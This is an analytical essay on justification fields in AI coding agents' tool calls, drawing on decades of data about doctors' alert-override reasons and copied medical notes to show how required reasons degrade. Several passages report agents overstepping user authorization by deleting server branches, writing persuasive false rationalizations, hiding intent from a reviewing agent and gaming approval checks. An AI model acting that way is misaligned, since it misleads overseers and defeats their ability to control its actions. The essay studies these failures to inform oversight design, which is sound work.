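# When required justifications for AI agent actions decay into boilerplate

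## What a justification field is and what it is for

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, often many in a row, such as reading files, running commands and sending network requests. Some of the software around agents has them attach a reason to an action, and the field that holds this reason is called a justification field. Similarly, clinicians have long had to enter an override reason in hospital software when they proceed despite a computer warning.

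Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches. A branch is a named line of work inside a code repository, and teams usually keep a copy of each one on a shared server. The agent might send this:

```json
{
  "command": "git push origin --delete login-retry",
  "sandbox_permissions": "require_escalated",
  "justification": "Pull request 412 merged login-retry into main on 3 March, and the user asked me to clean up old branches."
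}
```

The top line is the action, a command to delete the branch login-retry from the server. In the middle line, the agent requests permission to run the command outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where its commands normally run. The last line is the justification. The branch is imaginary, but the second and third parameters have the names that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which an agent told to "clean up old branches" listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command.

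A message like the one above is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Sending it changes nothing by itself. In the basic command-line tool that Anthropic offers to developers, for example, the model specifies a command and the developer's application runs it. An approval prompt can come between these two steps, asking someone to allow or refuse a single action before it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can do and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask.

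The reviewer is whoever answers the agent's request. In Codex, the user does this by default, but a setting sends requests to a second agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, that agent's only job is to decide whether a particular action should cross the sandbox boundary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier now decides most permission prompts on three of the paid plans unless the user changes the mode. A reviewer may also read a log of the agent's actions much later.

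Agents can produce a large number of justifications. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed a decision because they reached outside the sandbox. If each of those actions requires a reason, agents will write 10,000 reasons in about 140,000 actions. Anyone who runs such a field needs to know whether the ten-thousandth reason is still useful to a reviewer, which depends partly on what the field's designer asked the agent to write.

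### What three products ask for

Codex has the plainest justification field. OpenAI's *chore*, a routine update to the model's instructions, has the agent give a "short, 1 sentence explanation" of why it needs extra permissions. The agent makes these requests to do things such as write to a protected directory, access the network, rerun an important command that the sandbox stopped, or take a destructive step that the user did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI also tells the agent not to message the user before making the request, so the one sentence has to provide most of the justification for the action.

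In a later version of the instructions, which survives in an outside developer's copy of the Codex repository, OpenAI changed what goes into the slot. The agent now writes a short question to the user, such as "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" The parameter is still called "justification". But a question of that kind puts the action into friendlier words and gives no reason for it. (Codex has another "justification" as well, an optional note in which a person explains a standing permission rule. OpenAI gives the example "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval". The agent does not write that one.)

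Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Cursor GPT-5 System Prompt*, posted by a GitHub user, adiasg, and not by the company, contains what appear to be the product's tool definitions as of October 2025. Several tools have an "explanation" argument. If the copy is accurate, the agent had to explain a code search, which changes nothing, in one sentence on why it was using the tool and how the call "contributes to the goal". It could skip the explanation when running a terminal command or deleting a file. The sample explanations are also thin. For a search asking how user authentication works, for example, the explanation is "Find auth flow".

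Claude Code's command tool has a "description" field, which Anthropic explicitly says should not contain a reason. The agent is told to say what the command does, avoid words like "complex" or "risk", and use five to ten words for simple commands. For a command that throws away a programmer's uncommitted work, Anthropic's example is "Discard all local changes and match remote main". This tells a person who cannot read the command what it does, but not why anyone would want to discard the changes. The description is also optional, according to Anthropic's current documentation; only the command itself is required.

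Of three well-known coding agents, one has a true justification field, though its wording later shifted toward a question. Another has a field meant for reasons, but its own samples contain none. The third has a field for descriptions. A description may not even put the command into plain language. In an example approval request that OpenAI published for programmers in April 2026, the command fetches a web address, and the description is just the label "network-access" and the same address.

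### Four purposes that come apart

The obvious purpose of a justification field is to inform a reviewer before the action runs. The reviewer can already see the command and has other work waiting, which is presumably why the makers want a sentence at most. A good entry for this purpose gives the one fact the reviewer needs to decide whether the action should run.

An investigator reads the same words after the damage is done, knowing the outcome and with time to compare the entry with the rest of the log. In one incident Anthropic lists, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a server. The commands would show which branches it deleted, but an investigator would need something the agent wrote to find out how it had understood the instruction. Anthropic's guide to hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, shows users how to keep such a record by saving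 every command to a file with its description. The sample entry is for "ls", the command that lists a directory, and it reads "Lists files and directories". If the agent leaves the description empty, the file gets the words "No description".

Requiring a reason might also make the actor think. A person who has to write down why a branch should be deleted may notice that nobody checked whether the work was merged. For a language model, the order of writing matters because the model produces a tool call in sequence and cannot go back to change an earlier part. A reason written after the command therefore comes too late to change it. In the posted Cursor definitions, the explanation comes before the query in the code search tool but after the command in the terminal tool. Anthropic also lists the command before the description. Listing order does not guarantee writing order, since Cursor's sample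 search puts the explanation last even though the definition lists it first. For one tool, the notebook editor, the definitions prescribe the order in which the model must produce the arguments. None of these definitions presents reflection as an aim, and an agent that has already reasoned at length before the call may gain little from one more sentence.

Deterrence is the least well-supported purpose of a justification field for AI agents. A clinician or an engineer who knows that colleagues will see the stated reason may drop an action they would be embarrassed to defend. It is less clear what would deter a model in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues write that the main agent is optimized to finish the user's task, which inclines it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Requiring reasons could therefore lead it to write better-sounding ones without changing its actions. OpenAI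 monitors for attempts to game the reviewing agent and automatically stops a run after repeated denials, rather than relying on the stated reason to restrain the agent.

A field can serve one of these purposes and fail at another because each depends on something different. A justification informs a reviewer only if the reviewer reads it at the right moment, while a record only has to survive until someone needs it. Reflection depends on when the agent writes the reason, and deterrence depends on what the agent has learned to expect afterwards. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic removes the descriptions before the commands reach the classifier, so they cannot inform that reviewer, but a user who has set up the logging hook still gets all of them on file. In Codex, by contrast, the reviewing model receives the agent's justification as part of the structured request (Cunningham, 2026, *guardian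 initial feedback / tweaks*).

The same split appears within single entries, so a judgment of a field is incomplete unless it names the purpose. "Delete the login-retry branch from the server" is useless to a developer who reads the command fluently, but it may be the only part of the prompt that a newcomer understands. A mistaken reason misleads the reviewer who relies on it, but it may later show an investigator which wrong belief led the agent to delete the branch. This holds only if the agent acted on the belief it wrote down, since a reason made up to get past the reviewer misleads the investigator too.

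### Five ways an entry can be uninformative

A justification is informative when it gives a reviewer relevant information that the action itself does not show. For login-retry, the command already shows the branch name and that the server's copy will be deleted. To decide whether to allow the deletion, the reviewer also needs to know whether the work has been merged into the main branch, whose branch it is, and whether the user had the server in mind at all, none of which the command shows. Anthropic would have its classifier block the deletion in the incident above because the instruction was vague, the step was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only their local branches.

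By this standard, the justification in the opening example is decent but incomplete. The pull request number is new, relevant and easy to look up. The second half, about the user's instruction, doesn't help settle the question of server or own machine. It also adds nothing for the user who typed the instruction, though it would be new to a colleague reading the log a month later. How much an entry adds depends on what the reader already knows, and can be measured by comparing judgments made with and without the entry. Length is a poor guide to this, since "Merged in #412" would be nearly as informative as the full sentence.

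Entries can fall short in five ways, shown here for the same deletion.

| Kind of entry | What the agent writes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense | "n/a" | It has no content |
| Stock phrase | "Needed to complete the task." | It would fit any command |
| Restatement | "Remove the login-retry branch from the remote server." | It repeats the command in English |
| Promise not kept | "I will send the team the last commit's ID so that anyone can restore the branch." | The agent never sends the ID |
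| Specific but false | "I created login-retry this morning and nobody else has used it." | A colleague created it in January |

Blank fields are the least troublesome, since software can detect them and refuse the call. Refusing has a limited effect because an agent that would have left the field empty can write "n/a" or a longer entry that is no better.

Stock phrases are boilerplate in the strict sense, text that would read the same whatever the case was. One can test for them by moving the entry to an unrelated tool call and seeing whether it still fits. "Needed to complete the task" fits everywhere. A restatement of the command doesn't, because it mentions the right branch, so it looks more conscientious than it is. The test for a restatement is whether someone could have written it from the command alone. A search for repeated sentences also misses restatements, since each one has a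 different branch name or file path. Most of the sample entries that the three makers supply are restatements, which suggests that an agent can fill a log with them by doing exactly what its instructions ask.

The unkept promise is different because the entry can be sound when the reviewer reads it. An offer to circulate the commit ID is relevant and adds something the command doesn't show. It might reasonably change the reviewer's decision, because a team that has the ID has a better chance of recovering the work. The failure comes later, when the agent doesn't circulate the ID, and only someone who compares the entry with the agent's later actions will notice. Nobody is assigned to do that, because an approval prompt covers one action at a time. The relevant property is follow-through, which is whether the writer later did what the justification promised.

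False but specific reasons do the most harm because they look like good entries. Anthropic gives "this target is definitely agent-owned" and "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" as examples of persuasive rationalizations an agent could produce. A reviewer who believes the first will allow the deletion of a colleague's branch, and would have been better off with a blank field. The agent may believe the reason it gives. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes honest mistakes, such as an agent thinking a branch is its own when it isn't. The list also includes overeager behavior, in which an agent trying to help oversteps what the user authorized, and can be sincere but wrong about what the user approved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model deliberately hiding its intent may also write a request that looks harmless.

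An honest mistake and a deliberate concealment can have identical wording. To tell whether a reason is true, the reviewer has to check the repository to see who created the branch. Requiring agents to give specific reasons can reduce blanks, stock phrases and restatements, but it does not reduce false reasons, and it may increase them if an agent with nothing specific to report invents something.

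## Estimating decay from the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts

For more than twenty years, hospitals have collected the short reasons doctors must give for overriding alerts, and some have collected millions of them. These records are a good source for estimating how common each kind of bad entry becomes.

Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for cholesterol and a doctor orders amlodipine for blood pressure. Amlodipine raises the amount of simvastatin in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage, so the ordering software has a rule about the pair. It checks the new order against the patient's medication list and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning. To override it, the doctor usually has to pick a reason from a short menu, and many systems also have a box for typing one.

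The doctor has already decided to override the alert and needs nobody's approval, so the reason resembles an entry in an agent's log more than an approval request, though someone may still read it. *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary of a study by Amy Grizzle and colleagues, describes the reason as a way to assure the receiving pharmacist that the doctor considered the danger. In other systems, it is unclear who reads the reason. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found menu options that defer to another person, although other users often cannot see the reasons.

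### Four million overrides in Riyadh

In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues counted every medication alert at two university hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of the 4,446,730 alerts, or 95.2%. Each inpatient order set off more than three alerts on average. About 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, sometimes for a trivial cause. For example, making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths can set off several alerts.

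After overriding an alert, the doctor had to choose from a menu of eleven options and then saw a prompt for free text. One option was "No overridden reason selected", so a doctor could satisfy the requirement without giving a reason.

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
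| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Physician previously reviewed | 32,648 | 0.8% |
| Other | 32,141 | 0.8% |
| Pharmacist clinical judgement | 19,077 | 0.5% |
| Consulted physician, OK received | 14,389 | 0.3% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |
| Pharmacist reviewed drug interaction | 2,061 | 0.05% |
| Pharmacist reviewed allergy | 1,928 | 0.05% |

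The most common reason, "Physician approved override", is a stock phrase that would fit any override by any physician, and it only restates that the physician clicked the button. Together with the entries that have no reason, it makes up 81% of the total. Entropy can express this kind of concentration as a single number. "Physician clinical judgement" and "Physician addressed" are hardly more informative.

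"Physician reviewed drug interaction" looks more specific because it names a type of alert, but at least 19,510 of its 329,606 uses must have been for other types, since doctors overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts. Software could have caught these mismatches immediately by checking the chosen reason against the type of alert it had just displayed.

Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", presumably typed to get past the prompt. Some of the rest were misspelled stock phrases, such as "DR DECISOON". A few were informative. One doctor explained that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, and so had received all the prescriptions that day. About one override in a thousand came with a typed entry that had any meaning.

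More specific menus produce entries that look much better. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reviewed 6,551 overrides from 2020 at a hospital in Medina. In 33% of them, doctors said they would monitor the patient; in 27%, that they would adjust the dose; and in 26%, that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Only 13% had no reason. The comparison with Riyadh is rough, because the Medina data cover only drug interactions and the researchers regrouped the reasons by theme.

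The Medina doctors may not have given their reasons any more thought. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9%. Three options accounted for 87% of the reasons, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect the false alarms and pick "a meaningless reason", such as the default. So a doctor can choose a specific option as carelessly as a vague one, and the menu's wording determines what the boilerplate looks like. A reader would recognize "Physician approved override" as empty, but might take "will take precautions" to mean that someone is taking them.

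### Promises to monitor the patient

Checking whether such statements are true requires comparing them with what happened to the patient. Slight, Seger and colleagues did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) for 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software had three levels of drug interaction alert. The most serious required the doctor to stop one of the drugs before proceeding, and the least serious did not interrupt. The study covers the middle level, alerts for interactions likely to cause serious injury, which doctors could override by choosing one of five reasons. The hospitals had already pruned the rules to reduce false alarms, and doctors overrode 60% of these alerts, a far smaller share than in Riyadh.

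The researchers used data from 2009 to 2011 to pick the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, then randomly selected eight overrides by each, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs and set aside 158 overrides as inappropriate. A pharmacist then read the medical records for the remaining 338 to check whether they supported the clinician's reason. A physician independently checked 80 of these records, and the two reviewers agreed closely.

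| Reason chosen | Records reviewed | Borne out | Test applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) | An order for the right test within a set period |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) | A dose change as advised, or suitable monitoring if the alert named no dose |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) | Enough time on the newer drug |
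| Other, with nothing typed | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | A possible reason somewhere in the notes |

In the few remaining reviewed cases, doctors chose "No reasonable alternatives" twice, typed an explanation 18 times, and gave a combination of reasons a handful of times.

The monitoring periods were not strict. Doctors had three days to order a test for methotrexate, where delay is dangerous, but twelve weeks for creatine kinase, the blood test for muscle damage. The software also let them order follow-up tests while the alert was still open. Even so, doctors did not follow through on nearly two-thirds of the promises to monitor. Doctors chose "will monitor" for 218 of the 496 overrides, and the 121 are the more defensible ones. In the other 97, they promised to monitor a combination that the panel thought they should not have prescribed.

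"Already tolerated" did better, probably because it concerns the past, so the doctor can know whether it is true when choosing it. A promise depends on another step after the alert has closed, as Wright and colleagues point out about menu reasons of this type. The 80.8% is somewhat generous, because the reviewer accepted the claim if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and after five the level in the blood has nearly settled. This shows that the patient had taken the drug for long enough to react to it, but does not rule out harm.

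These figures probably overstate the problem for an average doctor, since the researchers deliberately chose the heaviest overriders. The records might also be missing tests done at other clinics. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that patients had tolerated the drug before. If the Boston results apply elsewhere, "will monitor" is one of the least reliable reasons as well as one of the most common.

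The 35.5% is more useful as a warning about an agent's justification field than as a forecast for it. An agent that says it will circulate a commit ID before deleting a branch is promising a future action, as is a doctor who overrides an alert with "will monitor as recommended".

### Sound decisions with poor reasons

Two pharmacists examined the patient records behind 307 of the overrides in the Riyadh table and judged 244 of them (79.5%) appropriate, which suggests that doctors were mostly not approving dangerous prescriptions. The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so 79.5% is not an estimate for all four million overrides. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it gives about 87%, although that figure depends heavily on 37 alerts about duplicate drugs.

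Alsaidan and colleagues do not report which reasons went with which decisions, but the totals set a minimum for the overlap. If 81% of overrides had no real reason recorded and at least 79.5% were sound, then at least 60% were sound but had no real reason recorded. In those cases, either the doctor knew something that justified the prescription or the alert was wrong, and the reason field did not record which.

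The Boston records show the same thing when the overrides are examined individually. When doctors chose "Other" and typed nothing, the pharmacist could find a possible reason in the notes for 70 of the 80 overrides. In 47 cases, the patient had previously been prescribed both drugs together. In Alabama, Masud and colleagues found that patients had already received the same drug before 70% of the allergy alerts, yet previous use is not among the nine most common reasons they list. The hospital's software already had a record of this previous use, which would have explained most of the overrides.

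A poor reason is therefore weak evidence of a poor decision. Judging by the Riyadh figures, a reviewer who refused every action with a boilerplate justification would mostly refuse sound ones. Accepting an unsound action is the more dangerous error. The Riyadh pharmacists approved all 18 of the overrides they examined on switching from injections to tablets, but only 16 of the 37 for newly recorded allergies. A reader could not have told from the words "Physician approved override" that an allergy override belonged to the riskier group, and the alert type, which the software already had, was a better clue.

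The judgments of appropriateness are hard to trust fully because they depend partly on the reason the doctor gave. Poly and colleagues report that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study, with wide differences between types of alert. They explain that the studies called an override appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and the reviewers could verify it. The Boston screen has the same weakness, because overrides marked "already tolerated" or "other" went on to the medical record review whatever the drugs were, which raised the share that passed. The Riyadh pharmacists relied on the patient's clinical situation, so their sample is better evidence that a decision can be sound when the reason is poor.

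### Whether reasons get worse over time

None of this establishes decay, because doctors may have written boilerplate from the start rather than slipping into it as they tired of giving reasons. The Riyadh table pools 31 months and the Boston sample pools three years, so neither shows whether a doctor's hundredth reason was worse than the first. No published study seems to track how the quality of individual clinicians' reasons changes as they receive more alerts.

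The Riyadh data might have shown when the boilerplate set in, because the researchers obtained monthly reports beginning the month after the hospitals switched to electronic ordering. But they published the reasons only as a single total. Entries other than "Physician approved override" and no reason at all make up 19% of that total. If overrides came at a steady rate, these entries would fill about six of the 31 months, so even if doctors began by always giving a fuller reason, they can't have kept it up for longer than about six months.

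Two studies tracked how often doctors overrode alerts over time, but neither shows how their reasons changed. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied ten years of allergy alerts for opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals. The override rate rose from about 85% to 89.7%, while the yearly number of alerts grew from 10,500 to 55,048. Doctors gave no reason for 44.9% of the overrides, but this figure covers the whole decade. In Seoul, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, tracked 993 doctors for 18 months. Their override rates were on average 4.9% higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. The system showed warnings beside the order without interrupting doctors, and it collected no reasons.

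*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), a study from Singapore, provides the closest evidence on individual behavior. It examined a new alert about urinary catheters left in for a long time, which can cause infections. The alert appeared whenever a physician opened the patient's record. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert until the record was next opened. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. Their average response time fell from 5.90 seconds the first time they saw the alert to 2.43 seconds by the sixtieth.

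The researchers also gave each physician a score for habit strength, which they updated after every alert:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(a_t - H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is a score for the strength of the habit before alert number $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one response moves the score. Every physician starts at 0 because the alert was new. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one of three values the researchers tried, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, after the researchers adjusted for stable differences between physicians.

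This fits the idea that people stop thinking about a prompt they see often, but there are other explanations. A physician who has read a warning once needs less time to recognize it, and may have good grounds to keep dismissing it for the same patient. Also, the average at the sixtieth alert includes only physicians who saw at least sixty. The study measures whether people avoid giving a reason, which they could do here with one click, but not what happens to the reasons when people must give them.

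Slight and colleagues found that staff physicians, the more experienced group, did what their override reason implied in just under half of the reviewed cases, compared with about three-quarters for the other prescribers. Experience might have taught them that nobody checks, but they might also have had busier clinics or left the tests to someone else. Comparing prescribers at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right. The medical evidence therefore gives a fair idea of how unreliable stated reasons can be in a mature field, but almost no idea of how quickly they become so.

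### Comments that exposed faulty alerts

Some doctors do write informative comments in the same systems. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reading override comments noticed that many expressed strong frustration with the alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Cranky comments*, using 36,369 typed comments from 2015 to 2017. They took the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, read up to 50 comments per rule, and checked the complaints against patient records and the rule's logic. They found 62 rules that were broken and 13 that could be improved. Together, these made up 27% of all the rules that fired during the period.

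One of the broken rules was about digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. One doctor responded to the warning with "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The rule fired whenever the laboratory had stored a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. After the repair, the alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474. Another reply, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", was to an alert recommending a beta blocker. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the rule's list left it out, so the alert appeared for patients who were already taking it.

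The comments averaged only 25 characters. How often people commented on a rule did not indicate whether it was faulty. Of the 20 rules with the highest comment rates, only 8 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. When the researchers instead ranked rules by the share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. The threshold was low, though, since a single confirmed misfire was enough to count a rule as faulty.

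The hospital group then began emailing all the comments every day to the team that maintains the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Between January 2019 and June 2022, users left 623,270 override comments. One comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led the team to another list without carvedilol. Adding the drug reduced the alert's firing rate by 97%.

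These comments were probably more useful than the typed entries in Riyadh, most of which were nonsense, partly because people wrote them only when they had something to say. Comments accompanied 1.8% of alerts at the Boston group and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. The alerts were also of different kinds, so the contrast isn't a clean test of voluntary against required text. The comments' usefulness also depends on who reads them and for what purpose. Most of the good ones give information about the alert that helps the person who can repair it, and fewer explain the prescribing decision. When Rubins and colleagues sorted a sample of override comments and separate feedback messages, only 22% gave a clinical exception or some other reason for overriding, such as "Patient discharging today".

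In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure in a trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record and would not close until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Comments were optional. The researchers call the required reason an accountable justification, an approach best known from trials on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. They said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement in 283 cases, review the chart in 188 and discuss the matter with the patient in 179. Another 182 times they chose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. The researchers acknowledge that some doctors may have chosen this to avoid giving one.

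Doctors also typed 98 comments. One was just "x", but some contained what a colleague would want to know, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once caused the patient dangerous swelling. In another comment, a doctor disputed the kidney disease diagnosis that had triggered the alert, writing "Does not have CKD". A comment that read "Never met him yet. This field is too early" identified the main fault in the design, which required a decision before the visit had begun.

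Samal and colleagues take the popular menu choices as a sign that doctors read the advice and had good clinical grounds to wait. That reading is generous, because the Boston doctors kept so few of their promises to monitor, and the researchers did not report whether anyone repeated the measurements. At the start of a visit, a promise to monitor was also one of the few honest answers available. The alert still had some effect, since doctors who received it placed the recommended kinds of orders more often than those who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%), and many did so outside the alert. The comments explained why doctors held back better than the menu choices did.

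Such comments are only useful if someone reads them, and until recently the volume made that difficult. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 comments in one year at Vanderbilt alone. After removing blanks, single characters, entries like "n/a" and "ok", and text that looked like passwords, they selected eight alerts and had two physicians and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, separately summarize the same 3,919 comments. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. They found GPT-4's about as clear, accurate and useful as the physicians', and more complete (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7).

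A language model can therefore summarize a large number of comments with little effort, and newer models should do it better. But a summary groups the reasons that many people gave, and it can't establish that any of them is true. The model also scored lowest on completeness out of four measures, and a summary of common themes could easily leave out the lone comment about the beta blocker.

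## Estimating decay from copied text in medical notes

Medical notes are a closer parallel to agent justifications than the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts. A doctor who overrides an alert has little room or reason to write much, so a careless entry usually looks careless. A language model, however, can produce a fluent, specific sentence as easily as "n/a". Doctors can similarly fill several pages of an electronic record with correct medical prose in seconds by reusing text, so a long, fluent note is no longer evidence that anyone spent time on it.

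Most of the evidence is about progress notes, which doctors write at each clinic visit, or daily for hospital patients, to record how the patient is doing and what should happen next. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, studied two Seattle hospitals whose bylaws require a daily note even if nothing has changed since the day before. Similarly, an agent that has to justify every tool call in a long task may have to write a new justification when its reasons haven't changed.

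### Three ways to fill a note without typing

The simplest way to write a daily note is to copy yesterday's and edit whatever has changed. Copied text was usually true when first written, and it stays in the note until a doctor notices that it is out of date. Doctors at the Seattle hospitals commonly copied the previous day's assessment and added the new one, so the notes, which averaged 886 words, grew into running summaries of the whole stay.

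A template supplies wording before the doctor has examined the patient. One for a physical examination might contain "lungs clear, abdomen soft", and the doctor is supposed to change whatever doesn't apply. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) warns that such defaults can put findings into a note that nobody observed. These findings may never have been true of the patient.

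Automatic import adds data to a note from elsewhere in the record, such as laboratory results, vital signs or the medication list. The values are normally correct when imported, but they lengthen the note and repeat what the reader could look up. In an agent's log, imported data corresponds to a restatement of the command, and a template default corresponds to a stock phrase. Copied text is more like a reason that was informative for an earlier action but may not fit the present one.

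### How much of a note is new

*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) measured reuse without comparing one note with another. This was possible because a software update at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco had begun to log where every character came from, according to the Healthcare IT News article *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*. The study covered 23,630 progress notes that 460 hospital doctors and medical students wrote over eight months. On average, the writers typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. Imported text includes template wording, according to *How Original*, an earlier abstract of the same study. Residents, the doctors still in training, typed about 12%.

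The log can't show how much a doctor thought, because a doctor may type a stock phrase or may reread a copied paragraph and rightly leave it unchanged.

Where no such log exists, researchers look for repeated text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analyzed every electronic note on adult patients at Penn Medicine, a large Pennsylvania health system, from 2015 to 2020. The dataset contained 104 million notes on nearly two million patients. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note. If the same run had appeared earlier in that note or in any earlier note on that patient, all ten words counted as duplicates. By this test, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

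Rule and colleagues compared each note only with the last one the same author had written about the same patient. They used sequence alignment, which finds stretches of words that occur in both notes in the same order. Suppose a whole note reads "Holding apixaban until surgery tomorrow. Patient is aware and agrees with the plan." (Apixaban is a blood thinner, which doctors stop before many operations to reduce bleeding.) If the next note only changes "tomorrow" to "Friday", every ten-word window of the thirteen-word note contains the changed word, so the Penn method would find no duplication. Sequence alignment would still match the other twelve words. Neither method detects paraphrases, which matters for agents because they can easily reword a sentence.

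At Oregon Health & Science University in Portland, clinic notes for returning patients had a median redundancy of 58.8% in 2018. The software logged 29.4% of the text as typed, 14.7% as copied and 55.9% as supplied by templates. The Portland clinicians copied far less than the San Francisco ones, probably because clinic visits are further apart than daily hospital notes. In the Penn data, likewise, daily notes that had to be comprehensive were mostly duplicate text, while notes on single events such as a phone call or an operation had much less. A justification for one action is more like a note on a single event, so it should need little repetition unless the field requires the agent to restate the background each time.

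### How the share changes over the years

Notes also provide evidence of change over time, which override reasons lack. Between 2009 and 2018, the median Portland note grew from 401 to 642 words, and median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between note writers, redundancy still rose by 0.7 percentage points a year, so new writers with more redundant notes can't explain all of the increase. New templates or billing rules might explain some of it. Portland had adopted its software in 2005 and 2006, so redundancy was already close to half within about four years, then rose eleven points over the next nine. If a justification field behaves similarly, much of the repetition will appear early.

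The Penn figures look more dramatic, with duplication in four common types of note rising from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise is probably an artifact of the collection starting in January 2015. A note from that month had almost no earlier notes to match, while a note from 2020 could have five years of them. Duplication also leveled off at a little under 60% as a patient's record grew.

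For the Portland clinics, multiplying the median note length by the share of text that was new gives about 210 new words per note in 2009 and about 260 in 2018. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could compute redundancy for only some of the notes. But it suggests that the main change was dilution, since the new text grew by about 50 words while the note a reader had to search grew by 241.

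In the same institution's intensive care unit, new text did shrink. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analyzed 60,127 progress notes from 2017 to 2022. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The notes grew by only a fifth, so the new text fell from roughly 1,650 to 1,000 characters per note. The supervising physicians used the same software for the same patients, but their copied share did not change. Their notes were less than a fifth as long, probably because they could leave the details to the residents.

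### One sentence through five daily notes

Suppose a doctor writes the apixaban sentence on Monday, and the team copies it forward for the rest of the week.

| Day | What happens | "Holding apixaban until surgery tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The doctor stops apixaban before Tuesday's operation | True |
| Tuesday | The surgeon operates | The drug is still on hold, but "tomorrow" is wrong |
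| Wednesday | The surgeon restarts apixaban in the morning | False |
| Thursday | The patient takes apixaban as usual | False |
| Friday | A weekend doctor takes over and reads the note | False |

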